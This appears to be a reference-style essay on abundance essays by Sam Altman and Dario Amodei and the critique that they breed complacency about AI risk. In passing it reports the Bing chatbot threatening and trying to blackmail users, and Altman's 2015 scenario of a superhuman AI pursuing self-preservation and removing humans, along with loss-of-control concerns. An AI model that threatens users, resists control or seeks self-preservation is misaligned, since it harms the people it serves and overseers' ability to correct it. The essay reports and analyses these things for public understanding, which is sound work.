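# Optimistic essays by AI company leaders and the charge that they breed complacency, 2024–2025

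## The company leaders, their earlier warnings, and the charge of complacency

Between September 2024 and September 2025, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of two leading AI companies, published several abundance essays, which describe the wealth, health and knowledge that AI could bring if its development goes well. The essays were widely read. People worried about AI's dangers responded with the complacency charge, the objection that such writing leaves readers and decision-makers less inclined to act against those dangers than they should be. Both men had publicly warned years earlier that AI might wipe out humanity, so the dispute is over what they chose to tell a large audience and what effect it had, not whether they knew of the danger.

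Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, with Elon Musk as co-chair. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped document how smoothly AI systems improve as they grow. In 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose.

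Altman published the first of these essays, "The Intelligence Age", on 23 September 2024. He wrote that humanity was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and that everyone could share in the gains if computing power became cheap. Amodei's much longer "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October 2024 and described what "powerful AI" could do for medicine, poverty and government. He used the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. In June 2025, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the climb to superintelligence had already begun and would feel manageable to the people living through it. That September, he posted "Abundant Intelligence", a shorter piece on the growing demand for AI, on his blog.

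### Alignment, loss of control and short timelines

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Microsoft had a small case of misalignment in February 2023, when the chatbot it meant as a helpful assistant for its Bing search engine threatened some users and tried to blackmail them. Nobody was harmed and people laughed it off, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) recalled in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*.

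Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. At full scale, it remains hypothetical. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) described a machine much smarter than people that pursues some goal and clears people away because they are using resources it needs, much as a person washing their hands clears away bacteria. The person has no ill will toward the bacteria, which cannot stop the washing.

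Someone with short timelines believes that human-level or stronger AI will arrive within a few years. The best-known example from the essays is Altman's remark that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024) reported it in Fortune the next day, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, which is at the long end of what counts as a short timeline. It was still a large change for Altman, who in 2015 had thought such a machine was "probably still decades away".

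### Warnings of extinction, 2015 to 2023

Altman wrote his two posts on machine intelligence some months before OpenAI existed, the first in late February 2015 and the second in the first days of March. *Superintelligence*, a newsletter essay from 2023, dates both to February. But Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), published on 6 March, dates the second post to that week, and VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, published on the same day as the second post, dates the first to the week before.

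In the first, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach the goals developers give them in ways nobody predicted. He reasoned that most goals could make use of resources people now use, and that self-preservation helps achieve many goals, so a capable enough system might wipe people out even if nobody had made it hostile. Progress could look slow and then speed up sharply once software began improving itself, and he was not sure humanity could survive this. He ended by criticizing people who agree that such a machine would be very dangerous but assume it will never come or is definitely far off. He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking", a version of the complacency charge that critics brought against him nine years later.

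A few days later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the US government and all others to regulate AI development. He wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities periodically. Past a certain point, he would allow development only on computers with no network connection, with a human approving each round of self-improvement. He wanted the first superhuman system to be required to follow a rule against harming humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to implement such a rule. He said superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but in his opinion that was "not the default case". At the end of the post, he thanked those who had read drafts of both parts, beginning with "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)".

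That June, in a conference interview, Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. He was presumably half joking. Galef (2015) reported the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, along with Altman's statement that if he were Barack Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

By 2023 ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and he was more guarded. On 16 May he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate, whose chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence back to him. Blumenthal then suggested, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him. He talked about jobs, described GPT-4 (OpenAI's newest model at the time) as "a tool, not a creature", and said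 he was very optimistic about the work people would do in future. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, observed that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that he had never told the senators what it was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction in that answer or in his written statement. In the statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, proposed that the government license or register models above a threshold of capability, and described OpenAI's precautions on privacy, children's safety, accuracy and disinformation.

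Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. More than 350 people had signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

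Amodei (2023) testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he sorted the dangers by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present. Within two to three years, he thought, AI might fill in the missing steps that stop most people from making a biological weapon. Later, people might struggle to control autonomous systems, and at the extreme there was a threat to humanity as a whole, which he called "at least potentially real". He based the forecast on three trends: the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms roughly doubled every year. Multiplied together, these trends increased effective computing power about six- to twentyfold a year.

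He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle category, because the most distant risks were too abstract for policy to address directly. Still, he told them that rigorous safety tests could slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He also explained why someone with these fears would build the technology. He argued that the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks, that American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often need powerful AI. The benefits he listed (faster treatments for cancer, cheaper energy, better education) read like an early outline of "Machines of Loving Grace".

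The leaders did warn about AI, but their warnings varied in severity. Altman gave the starkest ones in 2015, when he had no AI company of his own. In the 2023 testimony, Amodei put extinction at the far end of his list of risks, and Altman did not mention it even right after a senator quoted him on it.

### "Planning for AGI and Beyond" and its critics

An exchange in early 2023 previewed the later dispute. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published on 24 February, explained how the company meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He promised abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. He also wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", and that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world". To reduce the danger, OpenAI would gradually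 release stronger systems, so that society and the engineers could learn from each one and humanity would be less likely to have only one chance to get things right.

Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI from harming people. Soares afterwards published his line-by-line comments next to the final wording. He welcomed much of the draft, including the promise to treat the risks as existential, but rejected the case for gradual release. He thought that releasing weak systems first would still leave humanity with only one try, and he suspected that the argument was a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He also thought that capabilities were so far ahead of alignment that researchers could do many years of useful work during a pause.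 Altman did change some of the text. He now hoped to "minimize" rather than "avoid" situations with only one chance, and he added that safety progress needed to increase relative to progress in capability. Soares concluded that Altman had changed his wording to accommodate other people's views but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own.

Soares, though, called Altman's passage on abundance an understatement and believed that an outright utopia was possible. Critics like him agree that the benefits could be enormous and object only to the account of how humanity would survive to reach them.

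Before this exchange, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had responded to an OpenAI post about its plan for alignment research. In a write-up by Rob Bensinger, who worked with them, they disagreed with the plan but praised the company for having one and publishing it.

Alexander's reaction to Altman's post was closer to what critics would say in 2024. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing a beautiful statement on climate change, promising to act once it became a real threat, while continuing to pump oil. Alexander argued that if OpenAI really wanted society to adapt gradually, it would wait until people had adjusted to one system before releasing the next. Instead, ChatGPT came out in November, the Bing chatbot in February, and GPT-4 was due within months. The forecasting site Metaculus had also moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected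 this was an overreaction, but if the new date was right, alignment researchers had eight years instead of twenty.

Alexander considered the best case for speed. Researchers may learn more from strong systems than from weak ones, so a leading company might do better to save its caution for later, and an early scare might push governments to act. He doubted this case because every version required companies to become more responsible just as the stakes and profits rose. He had distrusted OpenAI since its founding, and in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) he had likened its plan to spread AI widely to mailing every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Even so, he ended by recommending that people thank the company and hold it to its word.

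### Four claims inside the charge

The complacency charge, as critics bring it against the abundance essays, contains four separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One charge is that the author leaves out misalignment. Anyone can check this by reading the essay, though people may disagree over whether a passing clause counts or whether a warning published elsewhere makes up for the omission. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* picked out two dangers from Altman's 2024 essay, neither of them misalignment: wars over scarce AI and AI as a tool for the rich. By comparison, Altman's "Planning for AGI and Beyond" covers both the promise and the danger in a few pages.

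Critics also say that these essays present a conditional best case as the expected one. Judging that charge depends on the wording, such as whether "could" becomes "will" and whether the "if" is dropped after the introduction, and on the odds the author gives elsewhere. In 2015, for example, Altman held that the good outcome was not the default. If he has since changed his mind, an essay that treats the good outcome as likely is at least sincere, and the question is then why he changed it.

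The claim that an essay makes short timelines sound ordinary is harder to test from the text alone, because the same calm sentence about superintelligence may soothe one reader and horrify another. Some of the evidence has to come from how journalists and readers responded, including whether they thought the essay described an upheaval or another product cycle.

The last claim is that reading the essay lowers urgency, meaning how soon and how strongly people think action on AI risk is needed. Close reading can't establish this. The best test would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either the essay or something else, then asks both groups the same questions about AI risk. Opinion polls from before and after publication are weaker evidence, because much else happened in AI during those months. Laws and safety budgets are even weaker evidence of any one essay's effect. The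 essay could even increase urgency, since a reader who learns that the head of OpenAI expects superintelligence in a few thousand days may well become more alarmed. Plain warnings are not reliably understood either. Altman's 2015 sentence was very blunt, yet Blumenthal still suggested that it was about jobs.

An essay might have all three faults of content without changing its readers' sense of urgency. The words "than they should be" also contain a judgment. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could agree that an essay calmed its readers and see nothing wrong with that.

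The hype objection is the opposite complaint, that company leaders exaggerate what AI can do, or how soon, usually to raise money or to draw attention away from present harms. Futurism took this view of "The Intelligence Age", joking that "a few thousand days" was a new measure of time that translates to an indeterminate number of years. Some people are equally suspicious of warnings. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who argued that a company which says its products might take over the world gets to sound exciting while appearing to criticize itself. By Chau's argument, the 2015 posts and the 2024 essays could both be advertising. The complacency charge depends on taking the forecasts more seriously than that. If AI progress stalls, the hype objection becomes stronger and there is less to be complacent about, while fast progress makes the calm tone of the essays harder to excuse.

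## September 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age"

Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September 2024. It is about a thousand words long, and most of it describes the future: a team of virtual experts for every person, a tutor for every child in any subject, and eventually a repaired climate and "the discovery of all of physics". These predictions rest on a short argument, and most disputes about the essay concern a step in that argument.

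Altman begins by arguing that people can do more than their grandparents could because they inherit better tools and institutions, not because their genes have changed. He concludes that "society itself is a form of advanced intelligence", and that AI will extend it.

Altman then turns to deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers on examples until they pick up the patterns. He says that it worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that people kept putting more resources into it. He makes the strong claim that humanity has found an algorithm that can learn the rules behind any body of data, and that gets better at hard problems with more data and computing power. He therefore thinks superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days". He says it may take longer but is confident that it will come.

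This inference is the weakest part of the argument as he presents it. The smoothest trend researchers had measured was in how well a model predicts text, and no one can work out from that trend when a model will surpass the best scientists. Altman gives no estimate of the computing power superintelligence would need. He admits that many details remain, then adds, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He may have had private results to support this. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) paraphrased his message to technical readers as a request to trust him because he was seeing things they wouldn't believe.

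Altman's last step is to argue that computing must become cheaper. He warns that if people don't build enough chips and power plants, AI will be scarce, countries will fight wars over it, and it will become "mostly a tool for rich people". On stage with an Axios reporter that same Monday, he said that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was "a nice aspiration" rather than a literal forecast. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, thought the passage on infrastructure was the real substance of the essay, an appeal to governments for power and other resources that money alone could not buy.

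### What "a few thousand days" comes to

If "a few thousand days" means 2,000 to 3,000, the period ends between March 2030 and December 2032, counting from the day of the post. Morris went up to 5,000 days, or June 2038. Futurism consulted a dictionary in which "a few" can mean up to eight, and 8,000 days would end in August 2046. Siegler was willing to accept anything short of 10,000, or early 2052. VentureBeat converted only a single thousand days, to 2.7 years, and remarked that this was much sooner than the five years most experts gave.

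Readers could therefore infer any date from 2027 to 2052, and Altman didn't say which he meant. The range matters for the complacency charge because a government that expects superintelligence in five years has to act very differently from one that expects it in twenty-seven.

### What Altman wrote about risk

Three passages in the essay discuss what could go wrong. The warning about scarcity is the most concrete. A little later, Altman says the new age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and "will not be an entirely positive story", but that the upside is so large that people owe it to the future "to figure out how to navigate the risks in front of us". He doesn't name those risks. Near the end he writes that there will be downsides, as with other technologies, and gives one example, a "significant change in labor markets (good and bad)". He softens even this by saying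 that most jobs will change slowly, that he has no fear people will run out of things to do, and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

"The Intelligence Age" does not contain the words "alignment", "safety", "control" or "extinction". A defender could reply that misalignment is among "the risks in front of us" or "the remaining problems". The second reading hardly helps Altman, since he promises that those problems will be solved and has just called it a mistake "to get distracted by any particular challenge".

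Altman writes that AI systems will become good enough to "help us make better next-generation systems", and presents this as a benefit alongside scientific progress. In 2015, self-improving software was the reason he was unsure humanity would survive. His language also softened, though by less, from OpenAI's 2023 post on AGI. In that post, OpenAI wanted to "successfully navigate massive risks". Nineteen months later, Altman still wrote about navigating risks but no longer called them massive.

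The first part of the complacency charge, that Altman leaves out misalignment, holds for this essay. The second part, that he presents a conditional best case as the expected one, largely holds too. He hedges the date of superintelligence, but he writes "will" far more often than "could" when describing its results, and his main condition for a good outcome is that people build enough infrastructure.

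Two academic readings reach similar conclusions. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the essay with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and found that both men concede a risk but make the concession part of the optimistic story before it can limit any claim. Barkett calls the passage on high-stakes challenges Altman's "single concession to risk", but Altman also warns about wars. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded the sentences of 14 texts by technology executives and investors for excessive faith in technology or resistance to it. Each text's score was its weighted count of the first kind, per thousand words, minus its count of the second. "The Intelligence Age" scored firmly on the side of faith, while Amodei's essay tempered its optimism with more counterarguments. Across the 14 texts, the most common response to a concern was to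 admit the risk, though often only as a lead-in to proposing more technology. Altman does this when he responds to the danger of scarce AI by calling for more chips.

Pérez-Urbina chose the weights and treats the scores as a guide to closer reading, so the scores are less authoritative than their decimal places make them look. Neither scholar studied how readers reacted.

### "A sales piece"

Gary Marcus, who had sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing in 2023, published a copy of the essay marked up with corrections. He called it "a sales piece, not a work of science", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way, and the future is bright* (2024). The reporter added, fairly, that Altman hadn't seemed to claim it was science. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and often attacks the AI industry, called it "drivel". Others were friendlier. In *Conviction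 and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, McKay reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick saw the essay as a victory lap and wondered whether it was premature, though McKay preferred the word "conviction".

Much of the commentary was about timing. heise online noted that Altman gave no reason for publishing when he did, but others pointed to OpenAI's funding round, which was about to close. Axios put the round at around $6 billion, at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, and wrote that it gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. In the first days of October, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

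In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, published in The Atlantic, David Karpf (2024) compared those figures with the $7 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly spending. He wrote that the valuation made sense once one saw that the company's main product was stories. He likened the essay to earlier Silicon Valley promises, from the dot-com boom to nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. In each case, the hard problems were supposedly solved and only details remained.

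Siegler also considered the funding round, but thought the United Nations was a more likely explanation. The General Assembly's annual debate was due to open the next day, and its theme included "leaving no one behind". Altman's closing paragraphs on jobs would suit an audience of politicians. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle which explanation is right, and both could be true, since a company that needs capital and power stations has reason to address both investors and governments.

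### The hype objection

The AI Now Institute made the hype objection most fully in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). AI Now studies AI's effects on society and is critical of the large technology companies. *The AGI Mythology* is about the industry's talk of AGI in general, but much of it applies to Altman's essay.

The term AGI dates from 1997, when it marked a contrast with expert systems, which followed rules within a narrow field. OpenAI and other companies adopted it in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. AI Now thinks the term suits marketing because nobody has settled what AGI is or when to expect it, so its promoters can always say it is close. The promised benefits are also so large that they seem to justify any harm or expense now. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate damage from data centers, arguing that people are bad at coordinating on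 climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Altman's essay contains the elements of Schmidt's reasoning, since he asks for lots of energy and lists "fixing the climate" among the eventual rewards.

AI Now argues that the promise also keeps investors paying for chips and data centers, and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI already does. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar Reagan administration program of the 1980s that sought broad advances in machine intelligence and failed to meet even its own goals.

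AI Now disputes the forecast itself by citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by their professional association, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This challenges Altman's main premise. But the association published the survey in March 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the result better shows what specialists believed around the time of the essay than whether Altman was wrong.

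AI Now differs most from the people who bring the complacency charge in its view of warnings about AI. It argues that talk of extinction also portrays flawed systems as all-powerful, which attracts customers and encourages an arms race with China. It says boosters and doomsayers spread "twin myths". The New Republic made a similar complaint in 2026 about an OpenAI policy paper, which it summarized as promising a technology that would solve all of humanity's problems as long as people stopped it from destroying civilization.

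The two kinds of critic would have wanted Altman to add different things. People who think the essay breeds complacency want a passage on how humans would keep control of a superintelligence, and what happens if they can't. AI Now would see that passage as more advertising, because it would repeat the claim that OpenAI is close to building something immensely powerful. Its researchers would rather read about the errors, costs and present harms of existing systems. The first group thinks Altman understated the danger, while AI Now thinks the companies invented or at least inflated it, so they cannot both be right about the same danger.

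Critics don't always separate the two objections. Axios spent most of its article on doubts about whether AI would deliver, yet it also complained that Altman "doesn't even bother to counter" the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its creators. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a position in between in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that superintelligence is imaginary but that companies can do real damage pursuing it. Karpf's objection to hype is also a kind of complacency charge, since he thinks that such stories keep "regulators and regular people sidelined" while entrepreneurs and investors build empires.

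### Commercial interest and sincerity

Both groups of critics point out that Altman ran a company that was losing billions of dollars a year and needed to raise billions more, which an optimistic account of the future helped him do. Critics of hype think this explains why he would exaggerate what AI can do, while those worried about complacency think it explains why he would leave misalignment out of the essay.

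The interest fits both accounts, so it can't be used to choose between them. It would also fit a third, in which Altman stressed the risk of extinction early on to win support for a safety-minded laboratory, then dropped the subject when it became inconvenient. A reader proposed this account in reply to Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). The motive is a reason to check Altman's claims against other sources, but it could equally well lead to warnings, promises or silence, so it doesn't show which claims are false.

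Lovely, a journalist, offers better evidence on whether the leaders invented their fears. If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect the heads of the largest technology companies to use it too. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that, in private, the concern was usually genuine. Lovely noticed that Altman, who had warned of extinction before, did not mention it in "The Intelligence Age", and suspected that investors had pressured Altman and, above all, that he wanted to avoid regulation. OpenAI had opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules.

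Altman plausibly meant what he wrote. He put the essay on his own website rather than OpenAI's, which VentureBeat took as a sign that it was his personal view. He also hedged the forecast, which he had little reason to do if he cared only about the funding round. Platformer pointed out that he had already described AI's social benefits in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about AI, granted in EDRM's *Can AI Really Save the Future?* that the essay may look like a sales pitch and barely touches on the dangers, but thought Altman should be taken seriously because of his inside knowledge.

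Sincerity and self-interest can easily coexist, and Barkett suggests that they reinforce each other. By writing about the fate of civilization, the head of an AI company casts himself as civilization's steward and comes to see the company's interests as part of that role. Sincerity would clear Altman of dishonesty, but a sincere optimist can still make readers complacent. The essay also doesn't explain why Altman had grown so much more hopeful since 2015.

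He came closest to an explanation in a later Fox News interview, which Lovely quotes. Asked what happens if the tool decides to take over, Altman replied that the internet is already smarter than any individual, that society is "vastly smarter and more capable than any one person", and that people know how to live with such things as long as no person or company has vastly more power than everyone else. Altman was using the opening idea of "The Intelligence Age" as an argument about safety. The obvious gap in the argument is that society is made of people and can't function without them, while the machine he described in 2015 did not need people.

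## October 2024: what "Machines of Loving Grace" argues and why Amodei wrote it

Amodei began *Machines of Loving Grace* by explaining why he had mostly avoided the subject of AI's benefits. His company does a lot of research on AI's risks, so people sometimes concluded that he was a "doomer", and he wanted to correct them. He wrote that one of his main reasons for focusing on the risks was that they were the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. He thought most people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be.

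He gave four reasons for his earlier silence. First, he thought effort spent on the risks did more good, because market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he said, while people's choices could greatly change the odds of a disaster. Second, he worried that an AI company's praise of AI looks like propaganda or an attempt to distract from the downsides. He also thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns. Third, he disliked the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he wanted to avoid the tone of science fiction. He thought uploaded minds and space travel might well be possible, but that talking about them put most people off and brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

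Amodei answered these four reasons with one for writing the essay. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough", he wrote. He argued that people also need hope, and an outcome good enough for everyone that they will put their quarrels aside to reach it. He has kept to this explanation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, he wrote that both safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he and Anthropic had often described the benefits better than some self-declared optimists. He said he felt obliged to warn about what might prevent a good future because the world could be so good.

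Amodei foresaw part of the criticism. He anticipated the hype objection when he worried about propaganda, and he came close to the complacency charge when he worried about seeming to distract from the downsides. But he did not consider whether a hopeful essay might leave its readers less worried. He assumed that people who can picture a good outcome will work harder to reach it, and he offered no evidence for this psychological claim. The assumption matters because of his point about leverage. If many of the benefits will come anyway and only the risks respond to effort, describing the benefits is worthwhile mainly if it leads people to act on the risks.

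### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei defines powerful AI by a list of properties. He has in mind a model, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, for which all of the following hold:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials or direct experiments this way, with more skill than the most capable humans.
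- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and do it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

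Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". When he wrote the essay, models already worked at the speed he described, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps twenty.

Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with hype. In a November 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he compared it to the word "supercomputer". Someone in 1995 might have said that supercomputers would one day sequence the genome, but computers got faster gradually, and there was no day on which they became supercomputers. He expects AI to improve just as smoothly. His forecasts still need a starting point because they cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

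Amodei mostly set aside the question of when that period starts. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and asked readers to assume it would come reasonably soon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes a Bloomberg interview in which he called 2026 the earliest date, though not necessarily the most likely one. He said he could imagine obstacles delaying it for a hundred years, but he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade".

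On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said he got the early date by extrapolating from recent progress. Models had been at about the level of a high school student two years before, then an undergraduate, and were now starting to reach the level of a PhD. Extending that trend gives 2026 or 2027. He called the method "totally unscientific", thought a mild delay was most likely, and predicted that people would quote the dates without his caveats.

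### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two predictions about how AI will change the world. In one, AI keeps building better AI until, within days, every possible technology exists. In the other, hardly anything changes, because progress depends on things that intelligence can't speed up. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had more sympathy in some ways for the second. Economists remember that computers were in wide use for years before they showed up in the productivity statistics.

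Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position in between. The marginal return to an input, such as labor or land, is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he lists five things that could hold back progress.

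One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished. Another limit is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence would have the same problem, though it might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

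The third limit is complexity. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another. Suppose an initial error ε grows as ε·e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. A forecast then remains useful until t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε), where Δ is the largest tolerable error. Making the first measurement ten times more precise adds (ln 10)/λ to that time, however precise it already was. Amodei made the same point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that exponentially more intelligence gives only a linear gain in foresight. He guessed that if people can forecast the economy one quarter ahead, a vastly smarter AI might manage a year.

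The fourth is people, with their laws, habits and governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fears have limited the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though all three work well. The last is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits loosen with time. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to get around them later, except where the laws of physics make that impossible.

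This framework helps identify which obstacle matters in a given field, but it doesn't produce a number of years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said his preference for five or ten years over fifty or a hundred was "just an instinct", which he had formed partly by watching Anthropic's customers. In a large bank or a government, he said, a few people see where AI is going but can't move the institution by themselves. When a competitor adopts the technology, those people can point to its example, and the institution begins to change.

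### The biology forecast

The most detailed forecast is for biology, a field in which Amodei developed methods for measuring proteins and built probes for studying small groups of neurons. He starts with a common objection, that AI can analyze biologists' data but can't give them more or better data. He replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job. It would design experiments and run them, either with laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

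Amodei estimates that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for observing living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, advanced microscopes and mRNA vaccines.

Amodei then argues that a larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small efforts that nobody thought promising, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could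 pursue them at the same time.

Ten discoveries a year would add up to 50 to 100 in five to ten years, as many as biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

The calculation works only if the rest of biology speeds up as much as the major discoveries do. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its present speed, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei argues that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, and AI would presumably speed up the remaining work too. But he gives no source for his estimates that there is one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive half of progress, so the result is a rough guess by someone who knows the field.

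Amodei doesn't predict more than a tenfold speedup because experiments involve waiting. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one. AI can run many experiments at once, but each still needs a certain amount of time, and researchers must repeat some of them before they learn what they need.

Amodei thinks clinical trials, an apparent obstacle to his forecast, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well, though he thinks two months would have been better. If AI produces drugs with large effects, he expects the process to take about a year from start to finish, which fits within the period his forecast covers.

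Amodei's list of results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, and curing most genetic disease. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more. As support, he notes that cancer death rates have dropped about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95 percent. The trend supports his claim that most cancer would disappear within a century anyway, but a 95 percent drop in that time would require a faster decline.

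The boldest item is a human lifespan of 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and that slowing aging is a different problem. He adds in a footnote that people might not know within ten years whether lifespan had doubled. On an aggressive timeline, he puts the whole list seven to twelve years away, between 2031 and 2036.

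### Minds, poverty, government and work

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and concludes that AI could help cure or prevent most mental illness in the same five to ten years. He also expects AI to help with everyday problems such as a quick temper or poor focus. He leaves out mind uploading, which he considers possible in principle but probably too difficult to achieve in that period.

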